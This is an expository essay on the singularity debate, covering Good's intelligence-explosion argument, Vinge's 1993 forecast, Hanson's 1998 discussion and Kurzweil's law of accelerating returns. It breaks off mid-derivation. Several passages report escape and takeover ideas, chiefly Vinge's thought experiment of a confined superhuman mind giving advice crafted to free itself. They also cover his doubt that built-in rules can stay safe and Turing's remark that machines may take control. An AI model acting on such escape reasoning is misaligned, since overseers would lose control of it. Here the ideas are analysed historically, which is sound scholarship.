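# The technological singularity debate of the 1990s and 2000s: Vinge and Kurzweil against Searle, Dreyfus and Brooks

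## What the singularity claim says and where it came from

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which technology creates intelligence greater than that of humans and change becomes too fast, or too strange, to predict with present models. The idea is older than its name, but it reached a wide public in the 1990s and 2000s, largely through two American writers. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, predicted in 1993 that superhuman intelligence would arrive by 2030. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for reading machines for the blind and electronic musical instruments, argued from 1999 onward that a similar future was coming. He relied on what he called the law of accelerating returns, the claim that technology speeds up exponentially because each stage supplies the tools for the next.

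Three academics disputed these claims on different grounds. John Searle, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, held that a computer does not understand anything merely by running a program. Hubert Dreyfus, another Berkeley philosopher, had criticised artificial intelligence research since 1965; he thought that human skill and common sense rest on a practical familiarity with the world that nobody can write down as rules. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who directed the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, accepted in principle that machines could be intelligent, but he doubted the schedule and thought that intelligence depends on having a body that acts in the world.

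### Three claims under one name

People who say they expect a singularity may expect different things. Yudkowsky (2007), an American writer on AI who expected one himself, sorted believers into three schools, each with a core claim and a bolder one.

He called one school Accelerating Change and named Kurzweil as an advocate. Its core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so anyone who expects the next few decades to resemble the last few will underestimate how much will change. In the strong version, change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so forecasters can predict when particular inventions will arrive, including artificial intelligence. The usual example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. At that rate, the number grows roughly a thousandfold in twenty years and about a millionfold in forty.

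Vinge's view is the Event Horizon school. It holds that human brains have produced all technical and social progress so far, and that once technology improves on those brains, the future will differ in kind from the past. The strong version of the claim is that nobody can predict such a future, because one would have to be as clever as a superhuman mind to know what it would do. Yudkowsky illustrates this with IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, since a person would have to play at its level to know where it will move. The analogy does not fully support the strong claim, because a weak player who cannot guess a single move can still predict who will win.

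Advocates of the Intelligence Explosion, among whom Yudkowsky put I. J. Good and himself, start from the idea that intelligence is the source of technology. If technology can in turn raise intelligence, the two form a feedback loop. The strong claim is that this loop then runs away like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement setting off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. Nobody in this debate had measured that average, but the outcome depends on it. If each improvement leads to 0.9 further ones, the series 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … adds up to ten improvements, whereas at 1.1 the total keeps growing until it reaches physical limits.

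A person can easily hold one of these views and reject another. Someone who extends Moore's law to 2099 and describes the world of that year accepts steady acceleration but rejects the horizon, because the description assumes that a forecaster can predict what far cleverer minds will do. Yudkowsky noted that this person is also at odds with the explosion, since machines that design machines would not keep to the pace of human engineers. An engineer who expects progress in chips to stall next year rejects steady acceleration, but could still accept the explosion, believing that a program able to rewrite itself would improve itself faster and faster on the hardware already installed. A biologist could accept the horizon and reject the explosion, expecting implants or drugs to produce people cleverer than anyone now living, whose actions the rest of us could not foresee, but thinking each further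 step harder than the last.

Yudkowsky complained that popular accounts mixed together the three versions of the singularity claim. Their core claims support one another, but the strong ones tend to conflict, so an objection to one strong claim, such as a proof that exponential trends always level off, may not affect another.

### Von Neumann's remark and Good's argument

The word "singularity" entered the discussion from mathematics. Stanislaw Ulam (1958) wrote a memorial article, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, about his friend, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped to found modern computing. In it he recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it made in human life. In Ulam's paraphrase, humanity seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity", after which its affairs could not go on in their familiar form. In mathematics,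 an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, so no trend on the way there shows what to expect at the point. It is unclear whether either man had this technical sense in mind.

Later authors have relied heavily on this one sentence. It is Ulam's recollection rather than von Neumann's own text, and it directly follows a worry that humanity might one day lose interest in science. It does not mention thinking machines. Von Neumann's own published writing also concerns technological change in general. Von Neumann (1955), in *Can We Survive Technology?*, observed that even smaller technical changes than those then in prospect transform political and social relationships. He was alarmed, in a passage that *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology* quotes, because the effects of technology had grown as large as the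 earth, leaving no wider area over which to spread any further acceleration. This is the first of Yudkowsky's core claims, with a little of the second. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, acknowledged that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity.

Alan Turing came closer to that essence in 1951, when he said that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage (Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The mechanism came from Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked under Turing as a wartime codebreaker. His argument takes up a single paragraph of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1965) and runs as follows.

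1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. The design of machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

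Step 3 follows from the definition and step 2. The argument therefore depends on whether anyone can build the first machine, and on step 4, for which Good gave no separate argument. Each machine may design a better successor, but the gains may shrink each time, as in the 0.9 case above. Surpassing any one person is also not the same as surpassing an industry of many thousands of engineers with factories. Later work has tried to fill the gap. Good treated all of this as one process, whereas Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes a feedback loop in software from loops in chip technology and in chip production. It predicts that the software loop will close first and the production loop last, because new factories take so long to build.

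Good answered two objections. The computer scientist B. V. Bowden had argued on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost, though he gave no evidence for that figure. The other objection came from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor for fear of losing its job. Good answered that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

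Good opened the paper with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He put the machine's worth at a "megakeynes", a million times one estimate of what the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth to the world, but added that the value could be negative because the human race might become redundant. His condition was that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it, which works only if it is already disposed to help, and he proposed no way of making it docile. Vinge thought the hope misplaced and wrote that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

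Good thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traced how his estimates changed. In 1959 Good predicted a really useful artificial brain in twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which means between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 his estimate was 1978, and by 1970 it was 1994, give or take ten years. All these dates have passed, and the forecasts were wrong. The five-step argument doesn't depend on them, because it is conditional and concerns what would follow from the first such machine, whenever it is built.

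### Why audiences of the 1990s were sceptical

Good was not alone in making bold predictions. On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, later a Nobel laureate in economics, gave a talk written with his colleague Allen Newell to a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh. In *Heuristic Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell (1958) predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics took seriously, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. They had some grounds for confidence, because their own program could find proofs of mathematical theorems, another machine played a fair game of checkers, and a computer at the University of Illinois composed music. But they admitted that such successes were still very few. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines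 that think learn and create arrived* (2020) points out that the chess prediction came true only in 1997, when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, after many doublings of computing power.

The theorem prover belonged to what people now call symbolic AI, which tries to produce intelligence by applying explicit rules to symbols that stand for things. A symbolic program for medical diagnosis might have symbols for fever and a stiff neck, and a rule for considering meningitis when a patient has both. Everything the program can do follows from rules that somebody wrote or that it derived from other rules.

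Other founders of the field made equally large promises. Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do, and Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in 1967 that the problem of artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. Muehlhauser, who read many of these forecasts in context, found them somewhat better than their reputation. In the same 1960 text, Simon expected people to keep an advantage in work on rough ground and in face-to-face services. Minsky denied making the notorious prediction, attributed to him by *Life* magazine in 1970, that machines would have average human intelligence in three to eight years. Many computer scientists were also less optimistic. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 per cent expected machines with adult human intelligence within twenty years, and 42 per cent thought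 they would take more than fifty.

The second, more recent disappointment was the collapse of the expert systems industry. Around 1980 companies began to buy these symbolic programs, which encode specialists' knowledge of one narrow field as rules. One of them configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving the firm an estimated 40 million dollars a year. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. But the systems failed badly on cases their authors had not foreseen, and their rules were expensive to keep up to date. Wikipedia's *AI winter* dates the collapse of the market for Lisp machines, specialised computers for running AI programs, to 1987, and the end of new AI spending by the American government's Strategic Computing Initiative to 1988. Historians disagree about whether an earlier slump in the 1970s counts as an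 AI winter. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a history column in Communications of the ACM, argues that there was no winter in the 1970s and that the real one came in the late 1980s.

The crash probably counted against Vinge more than it should have. Muehlhauser judges that the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about useful narrow products and had little to do with human-level machines, so the crash was evidence against the business plans more than against a forecast of superintelligence. It did weaken the idea that a mind is a large enough stock of rules. The boldest test of that idea was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to encode common sense by hand. By 2017 his team had entered 24.5 million rules, and IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* found Cyc still nowhere near general intelligence.

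Many researchers had meanwhile turned to other approaches. Some returned to neural networks, programs of many simple connected units that learn from examples. To teach a network to recognise the letter A, its trainers show it many letters instead of giving it a rule. After each mistake, a procedure slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections between units, until the answers come out right. Good had predicted in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain a vast artificial neural net and learn the meanings of words through reward and correction, much as a child does. Funding nearly vanished after Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that simple networks of this kind have severe limits, and the field revived only in the 1980s. Even then, according to another column in Communications of the ACM, people were more likely to call the work machine learning than AI. In robotics,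 Brooks was building small machines that reacted directly to sensor readings, without an internal model made of symbols.

Hardly anyone was still publishing dates for human-level machines. The collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser examined contains only three individual ones made between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. All three projected when growing computing power would match an estimate of the brain's. Vinge and Kurzweil both built on this kind of evidence, whereas Simon had relied on what a few early programs could do. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, credit Moravec with setting the movement's main direction and Kurzweil with popularising it. They also compare the movement's ideas to Jewish and Christian apocalypse, which has the same structure of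 a corrupt present, a coming rupture and deliverance from the body. The comparison made many listeners uneasy. The likeness may help explain the idea's appeal, but it is not evidence about whether computers will match the brain.

### Strong AI and the three questions in dispute

Searle and Kurzweil used the term "strong AI" differently, which caused lasting confusion. Searle, who introduced it in 1980, meant the thesis that running the right program is enough for having a mind. Kurzweil used it for machine intelligence that matches or exceeds human intelligence. A machine that outperformed every scientist but had no inner life would be strong AI in Kurzweil's sense, and it would not refute Searle's argument against strong AI in his own sense.

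So the protagonists were often answering different questions. Searle asked whether a machine could have a mind, with understanding and consciousness, and denied that a program could ever be enough. His question matters less to Good's argument than it may seem to, because Good defined his machine by what it can do, and a machine with no understanding could meet that definition if it designed better machines. Vinge was less careful on this point. He wrote of computers that are "awake", and granted that there might never be a singularity if Searle's critique is valid.

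Dreyfus asked whether any known method of building AI leads to human-level ability. Someone could answer no and still allow that an unknown method would succeed. Answering yes is also compatible with Searle's view of minds.

The last question is when, and Brooks had the most to say about it. He granted that people are machines and that engineers might one day build others as capable, but he thought Kurzweil's dates were unfounded. Missed dates are evidence about timing but only weak evidence on the other questions. A computer beat the world chess champion thirty years later than Simon and Newell had predicted, which counts against their sense of timing but not against the possibility of such a machine.

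## Vinge's 1993 prediction of superhuman intelligence by 2030

Vinge had been speaking of a singularity for about a decade before he set out his case at length. In a 2001 interview included in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he traced his use of the term to a scientific panel in 1982. It occurred to him there that soon after anyone built a machine equal to a human mind, the creative impetus would no longer come from people, and what followed would be in some sense unknowable. He made the point in a 900-word column for Omni magazine in January 1983. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge calls the column his "first in-print fling at the Singularity".

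In the column, Vinge compared the coming change to the space-time at the centre of a black hole. He was partly complaining as a novelist, because he thought it had become impossible to write a realistic story set more than a century ahead without an intervening nuclear war to hold back progress and keep the world intelligible.

### The forecast and its grounds

The full argument came ten years later, at the VISION-21 symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored on 30 and 31 March 1993. Vinge told the audience that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He saw four ways in which it might happen:

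- Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network might "wake up", together with its users, as a single superhuman entity.
- The link between person and computer might become so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain itself.

Having four possible routes to superhuman intelligence made Vinge more confident that one would work. But he also noted that the first three depend largely on better computer hardware, so a halt in hardware progress would probably block all three. The four routes therefore justify less confidence than they would if they were independent.

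Vinge based the date mostly on the hardware trend described in Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children*. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that for thirty years, AI enthusiasts had been promising results within the next thirty. To avoid a deadline that kept moving, Vinge gave specific years, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The summary at the head of the paper sets an earlier deadline of thirty years from the talk, which was 2023. The 2030 limit had not yet passed in late 2026.

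Estimates of how much computing a brain does were guesswork. Vinge reported on a workshop that the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation held in August 1992 on how to build a machine that thinks. Most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, between 2002 and 2032, which fits Vinge's window. A minority thought the largest machines of 1992 were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people assumed, in which case the gap might be a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubled every two years, closing that gap would take about sixty-six years, until the late 2050s.

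Vinge also did not think that hardware would be enough. He expected the software to need many false starts, and concluded that self-aware machines would probably appear only once hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain. The hardware trend line therefore shows when a serious attempt becomes possible but not how long it will take, and Vinge had no comparable trend for software.

Vinge relied on an analogy with evolution to predict what would happen next. Animals adapt to new problems, but often no faster than natural selection allows, because a new trait must be tested by whether the creatures that have it survive. People can imagine several courses of action and discard the bad ones, which Vinge thought lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that run such simulations even faster would open a gap like the one between humans and other animals. Since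 these machines could also create more intelligent successors in even less time, he thought the decisive change might take a month or two, or even a day or two. He acknowledged that he had only analogies for this stage.

Vinge named some signs that superhuman intelligence was approaching. Automation would take over higher and higher levels of work until it caused lasting unemployment, and radical ideas would become commonplace ever sooner. The final step might surprise even the researchers responsible for it, who would believe they were only adjusting parameters.

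### Why he thought nobody could stop it

Vinge held that if the singularity can happen, it will. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that banned the research would only ensure that someone else made the advances first. He thought this would hold even if every government understood the danger and feared it. This is a good argument against a ban by a single country, but it is weaker against a joint ban that the parties could verify and enforce. Vinge did not examine whether such a ban was possible.

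Vinge was equally doubtful that such a machine could be controlled. K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, had proposed confining superhuman machines physically or binding them by rules, so that people could inspect their results and use them safely. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. At that ratio, the prisoner lives through a year in about thirty-two seconds of the masters' time. Vinge argued that, given years of his own time, the prisoner could surely devise helpful advice that would also set him free. He thought that any built-in rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable, and that competition would then favour the more dangerous models.

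The prisoner is an example of what Vinge called weak superhumanity, a human-like mind that only runs faster. Strong superhumanity would be a better kind of mind. To show the difference, he imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of living as a dog would produce any human insight. He evidently thought not, though he allowed that cleverly rewiring the dog's mind first might give a different result.

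The distinction between weak and strong superhumanity reveals a gap in Vinge's forecast. Faster hardware can make a human-level mind weakly superhuman almost automatically, but a strongly superhuman mind needs a better design, and a trend in hardware is not evidence that anyone will find one. Yet the strange world he expected after the singularity depends on strong superhumanity. He imagined minds that exchange thoughts much faster than speech allows and that copy and merge parts of themselves, so the number of separate selves would no longer be fixed. He thought ordinary ideas of good and evil would fit such a world badly because they assume isolated, unchanging minds.

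### Intelligence amplification

Vinge thought that joining people with computers and networks was probably a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than building a separate AI, which was the approach most people imagined. He called the first approach intelligence amplification. Evolution has already solved the hardest design problems in the human brain, so engineers could add to it without first working out what a mind is and building one from nothing. He believed that the process had already begun, and that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any existing written intelligence test.

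Several of Vinge's proposals needed only an ordinary computer science department. He suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, to find out how much a strong program could help a human player. He wanted decision-support software in which the user guides the program as much as the program informs the user, and portable access to networks so that people could work away from their desks. He thought the internet was advancing faster than any of the other projects and might bring about the singularity first. He already credited Usenet, the discussion network of the time, with keeping computer systems running, because administrators relied on its collective advice.

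Vinge thought direct connections to the brain were further off. A link carrying only 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who otherwise had to pick words from menus. A link to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but surgeons would need to know the fine structure of the visual system and place a huge web of electrodes precisely. He therefore suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains might grow around the connection as they formed.

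Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification would be clearly safer than AI, but he admitted that it was not. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplified individuals could become a sinister elite. Humans also evolved to be competitive over millions of years, so Vinge thought that a creature built from scratch might be more benign than an enhanced person.

### Hanson's discussion of 1998

The economist Robin Hanson, then a health policy scholar at Berkeley, thought conversations about the singularity ranged too widely to test anything. He invited 34 people to comment specifically on Vinge's version (*A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson 1998). Thirteen did so, Vinge answered them, and an open debate followed in September on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology.

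Many of the commentators accepted that superhuman machines were possible but objected more to the claim that nobody could know what came afterwards. In a 1995 interview with Wired, Vinge had said that things are "completely unknowable" beyond that point. He liked to compare people trying to understand posthumans with goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson replied that a goldfish fails to understand people because it cannot think abstractly at all. Humans can, and they have general theories of language, logic and computation that apply to minds very unlike their own. A group of people can also understand and manage systems that are too complex for any one member.

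The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that some limits apply to any intelligence, however great. In known physics, for example, no signal can travel faster than light, and computer scientists have proved that certain problems have no efficient solution. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought one might predict a good deal by asking what values the builders would give their machine. He added that if the future were truly unknowable, nobody would have a reason to try to bring about a good one, since no action could be expected to help more than any other.

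Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, used the animal comparison to argue that posthumans might be partly predictable (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). He pointed out that a butterfly knows nothing of human society but correctly treats a person as a large animal to avoid, and that lice and cockroaches do well in human company. People might likewise predict the parts of posthuman behaviour that matter to them while missing nearly everything else. This is a sound argument against total unknowability, but it gives little comfort, because people could still fail to foresee a lethal threat, as cockroaches fail to foresee insecticide.

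Vinge softened his position and restated it as two claims. The first was that superhuman intelligence seems plausible if technical progress continues for some years, and the second was that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He said he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, although his intuition still favoured the stronger version. He had also come to find a tamer picture plausible, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman mind is no deeper than a human being but draws on an enormously better unconscious, so that it would seem like a person with extraordinary intuition. He said he had chosen the word "singularity" because in general relativity, as in mathematics, it marks a place where a simple, smooth model fails and a more complicated one has to replace it. He had not meant that anything becomes infinite.

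After that concession, the dispute was about speed. Hanson (1998) observed in *Singularity* that few thoughtful people would deny that superhuman machines might appear and transform the world beyond recognition over the next billion years. Vinge's claim was radical because he predicted the machines within decades and the transformation within a few years after that.

### Feedback and diminishing returns

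Vinge argued for a fast transition by analogy with evolution. Hanson read this as a claim that progress speeds up as the processors involved get faster, and he saw two problems with it if progress is measured by economic growth. The rate of economic growth rose greatly over the hundred thousand years before the twentieth century, while the human brain ran at the same speed. In the twentieth century, computers became enormously faster, but the growth rate did not increase much.

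Finney answered that computers might have to pass a threshold before they mattered, and that they still did too little of the world's thinking to show up in the figures. Once they did most of it, problem-solving might grow as fast as computing power. Hanson agreed that this was a plausible way to think about growth, but calculated that the economy would then double perhaps every two years. That would be extraordinary by historical standards, but far slower than a transformation within days.

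Yudkowsky had published the sharpest version of the feedback argument, and Hanson discussed it on the list. Suppose that computer speeds double every two years and that the researchers doing the work are computers. The first doubling takes two years. The computers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These times add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + …), after which computing power is, in theory, infinite.

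The argument rests on an unstated assumption that each doubling of computer power takes the same amount of thought as the one before. Hanson doubted this, arguing that engineers make the easiest improvements first, just as teachers start with the most valuable ideas, and that later ones take more work. Computers had made chip designers more capable for decades, yet Moore's law had not accelerated, because the design problems had grown harder at the same time. The world's population had also tripled since 1930 without a matching fall in the time computers took to double in power.

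One formula covers both positions. If each doubling needs *d* times as much thought as the last, then after *n* doublings the machine researchers think 2ⁿ times as fast, and the next doubling takes 2 × (*d*/2)ⁿ years.

| Growth in difficulty per doubling (*d*) | Years for successive doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Yudkowsky's assumption) | 2, 1, 0.5, … | Runaway after 4 years |
| 1.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.125, … | Runaway after 8 years |
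| 2 | 2, 2, 2, … | Steady exponential growth |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4.5, … | Progress slows down |

Diminishing returns therefore prevent a runaway only if they are steep enough to cancel the gain in speed. Hanson's historical evidence suggests that *d* is greater than 1, since more researchers with better tools only kept the doubling time constant. It does not show whether *d* is above or below 2.

Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the scenario as an illustration of positive feedback rather than a forecast. It left out improvements in the quality of thought, which he expected to matter more than speed. He claimed that, given a computer equal to the brain and an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could have a transhuman machine running within five years, but he offered no measurement of how returns on such work change. Damien Sullivan, another participant, pointed out that part of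 the loop was already closed, because engineers used each generation of chips to design and simulate the next. The result so far was exponential growth, and he saw no reason why completing the loop should make it explosive.

The philosopher Max More argued that a very fast mind would still have to wait for the results of experiments, raise money and work with slower people and companies. He also doubted that machines with human-level intelligence would quickly produce something better, since humans have not managed it. He expected a surge rather than a singularity. Vinge still thought the transition would probably be very fast, but he agreed that a slow one would be far safer and said he hoped for it.

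The debate ended without agreement. In the exchange among Finney and colleagues, Vinge ranked outcomes by likelihood. The most likely, he thought, was a "very hard takeoff" (a transition within days or hours) starting in networks of many small computers. Hanson replied the same morning that he was giving up trying to focus the debate on Vinge's version, and complained that Vinge held dramatic opinions about timing but would not elaborate on or defend them. On the speed of the transition, the complaint seems fair, because Vinge's answers repeated his 1993 analogy and added no estimate of how returns would change.

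### How the forecast could fail

Vinge said more about how he might be wrong. In his 1998 ranking, he put second the possibility that there would be no singularity because programmers would fail to manage complexity. He had described such a failure in the original paper, where he cited the arguments of Searle and of Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist who holds that human understanding involves something no computer program can reproduce. If either was right, or if neurons compute far more than most people supposed, Vinge expected hardware progress to begin levelling off in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. There would be very powerful machines, but none would ever become conscious.

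Unlike most forecasters, Vinge named a sign that would count against his prediction, a levelling off in hardware growth, and said when it would appear. This is a poor test of Searle's view, because a program can lay out a chip without understanding anything, so hardware could keep improving even if Searle is entirely right. It is a much better test of whether design can be automated, and the levelling off did not appear on time. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) still described exponential hardware growth as continuing and treated its levelling off as one of several possible futures.

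The science fiction writer Bruce Sterling said in a 2004 talk, summarised on the Long Now Foundation's *The Singularity* page, that it was almost 2005 and the world was still intelligible. He called the singularity an end-of-history notion that was "showing its age". It was too early for this to refute Vinge's forecast, because the period he had predicted had not yet begun.

Software was the possible failure that Vinge took most seriously. In 1998 he had proposed "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", that the best achievable effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. If a machine a million times as powerful as some starting point could run software of effectiveness 6, a machine a million times more powerful again would reach only 12. Exponential growth in hardware would then give steady, unspectacular growth in what computers can do. Vinge did not claim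 that the law was true, and he admitted that he had not said how to measure effectiveness.

On 15 February 2007, Vinge gave a talk in San Francisco about this possibility, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007). He still called the singularity the most likely outcome short of catastrophe, but he described an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which nobody learns to write the software. Large projects fail so badly that their owners abandon them. Buyers stop paying for faster chips that no one can exploit, so manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law fails even though physics would allow further progress. By 2040, ageing enthusiasts in retirement homes are asking what happened to the singularity.

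He sketched three longer futures that might follow. In a return to MADness, named after the Cold War doctrine of mutually assured destruction, environmental stress drives nations back to nuclear confrontation. The Golden Age is a peaceful world with a smaller population, good education and long lives. Vinge thought a Wheel of Time, in which civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers, more plausible, and he recommended self-sufficient settlements in space as insurance. He still expected rapid change if machines did surpass humans. According to the Long Now Foundation's *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007) page, he answered "About four hours" when someone asked how long machines would be clever enough to exterminate humanity but not yet wise enough to keep it.

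### The runaway and the evidence of 2026

In his 1998 replies, Vinge had also named a sign that would favour the singularity over the age of failed dreams. If people kept building the largest systems by conventional engineering, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they turned to biological methods with less predictable results, the singularity was probably on its way, and in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might best be described in animal terms. In the 2005 talk he included neural networks among these methods and described programming as training or teaching. The shift to such methods has largely happened, since the leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks. That is good evidence against a future in which software never gets past hand-written code, but it leaves open whether these systems speed up their own development.

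The relevant measure is the rate of progress. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported in 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling of that rate. Anthropic competes in this field, so outside confirmation would be valuable, but the finding bears directly on the argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky.

The finding is compatible with machines doing a great deal of the research. Suppose machines take over a fraction *f* of the work and finish it instantly, while people do the rest at their old speed. Research then goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. It is only a third faster when machines do a quarter of the work, twice as fast when they do half, and ten times as fast when they do nine-tenths. A laboratory could therefore automate many tasks and speed up only modestly, then speed up sharply as it automated the last ones, unless those included experiments that cannot be sped up.

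Even a lasting doubling would not by itself be the runaway that Vinge predicted. Hanson pointed out in 1998 that one improvement in the speed of thought may raise output only once, after which growth continues at its former rate. A runaway requires each gain to shorten the wait for the next, which means that *d* stays below 2 in the formula above. The absence of a sustained doubling indicates that no such process was visibly under way when Anthropic looked. It is weaker evidence about later years, because the loop that Good and Vinge described begins only when machines can do all of the design work.

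## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Vinge based his date for the singularity on a trend in computer hardware that Moravec had described. Kurzweil extended the same kind of trend, but he also claimed to know its cause, which would make the extrapolation more reliable. He presented the cause as a law in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and again in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil 2001) sets out the data and the equations.

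### What the law claims

The law applies to what Kurzweil calls evolutionary processes, which include both the evolution of living things and the development of technology. Each stage of such a process produces more capable methods, which the next stage uses. DNA let living things keep a record of earlier experiments, so later evolution went faster. The first computer designers drew circuits on paper, while their successors used computers to work out many of the details. Kurzweil concluded that the rate of progress grows exponentially, multiplying by the same factor over equal periods of time.

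People also spend more on computing, and on improving it, as it gets cheaper. Kurzweil thought that this makes the rate of exponential growth itself grow exponentially, which he called double exponential growth. A computer's power would then double in less and less time, rather than at a fixed interval such as every two years.

Kurzweil argued that any single method, which he called a paradigm, eventually reaches a limit. One of his examples was the shrinking of transistors on a flat chip. Progress within a paradigm follows an S-curve, slow at first, then rapid, then flat. Before it flattens, research money moves to the alternatives, and one of them starts a new S-curve. In his account, the long exponential curve is a chain of these S-curves. In *celebrating* (Kurzweil 2020), an essay he reissued for an anniversary of his 2005 book, he described how engineers in the 1950s made vacuum tubes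 smaller until the tubes could no longer hold a vacuum. By about 1960, transistors already had a market in portable radios and were ready to replace them.

Critics often point out that rabbits introduced to Australia multiply exponentially only until the food runs out. Kurzweil replied that an evolutionary process draws on two resources that are practically unlimited for now, its own growing stock of methods and the variety of its surroundings. Those surroundings supply mutations in biology and new ideas and markets in technology. He accepted that matter and energy limit how much computing is possible, but expected that limit to become important only after the twenty-first century.

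Kurzweil also applied the law to the long history of life and technology. He noted that the first cells took billions of years to evolve and the body plans of the Cambrian period tens of millions. Fire, sharp edges and the wheel took tens of thousands of years. By the year 1000 a major change in technology took a century or two, and by 2001 only a few years. *Law of Accelerating Returns*, an online collection of passages from his books, claims that the law predicts the emergence of technology itself, though nobody had made that prediction beforehand.

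### The record of 49 machines

Kurzweil's best evidence is a chart of 49 well-known calculators and computers spanning the twentieth century. For each, he calculated how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. He plotted the results on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth appears as a straight line, and got a line that curved upward. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and by 2001 it was doubling every year.

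The chart begins with electromechanical calculators like those used in the 1890 American census, followed by machines built from relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and finally integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only integrated circuits, so Kurzweil called it the fifth paradigm. He expected it to end by 2019, when transistors would be a few atoms wide, and thought that three-dimensional circuits would follow, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes.

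He fitted a formula to these data. If *C* is the number of calculations per second that 1,000 dollars buys, then

log₁₀ *C* = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.

The formula gives 0.00001 calculations per second in 1900 and about 2.5 billion in 2000. Its doubling time falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 2.2 years in 1950 and 1.2 years in 2000, and would be ten or eleven months by 2026. But Kurzweil could adjust the formula's three constants to match the historical record, so a good fit to the twentieth century was to be expected and is weak evidence about the twenty-first.

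### Equations that stay finite and equations that do not

Kurzweil also tried to derive the curve from assumptions about how knowledge produces computers. He used three variables:

- *V* is the power of computing, in calculations per second per unit of cost.
- *W* is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers.
- *t* is time.

Kurzweil assumed that computing power is proportional to knowledge (*V* = *C*₁*W*) and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power (*dW*/*dt* = *C*₂*V*). Substituting the first equation into the second gives *dW*/*dt* = *C*₁*C*₂*W*. Knowledge therefore grows at a rate proportional to itself, which makes its growth exponential. If *C*₁*C*₂ is 0.35 per year, knowledge and computing power both double about every two years.

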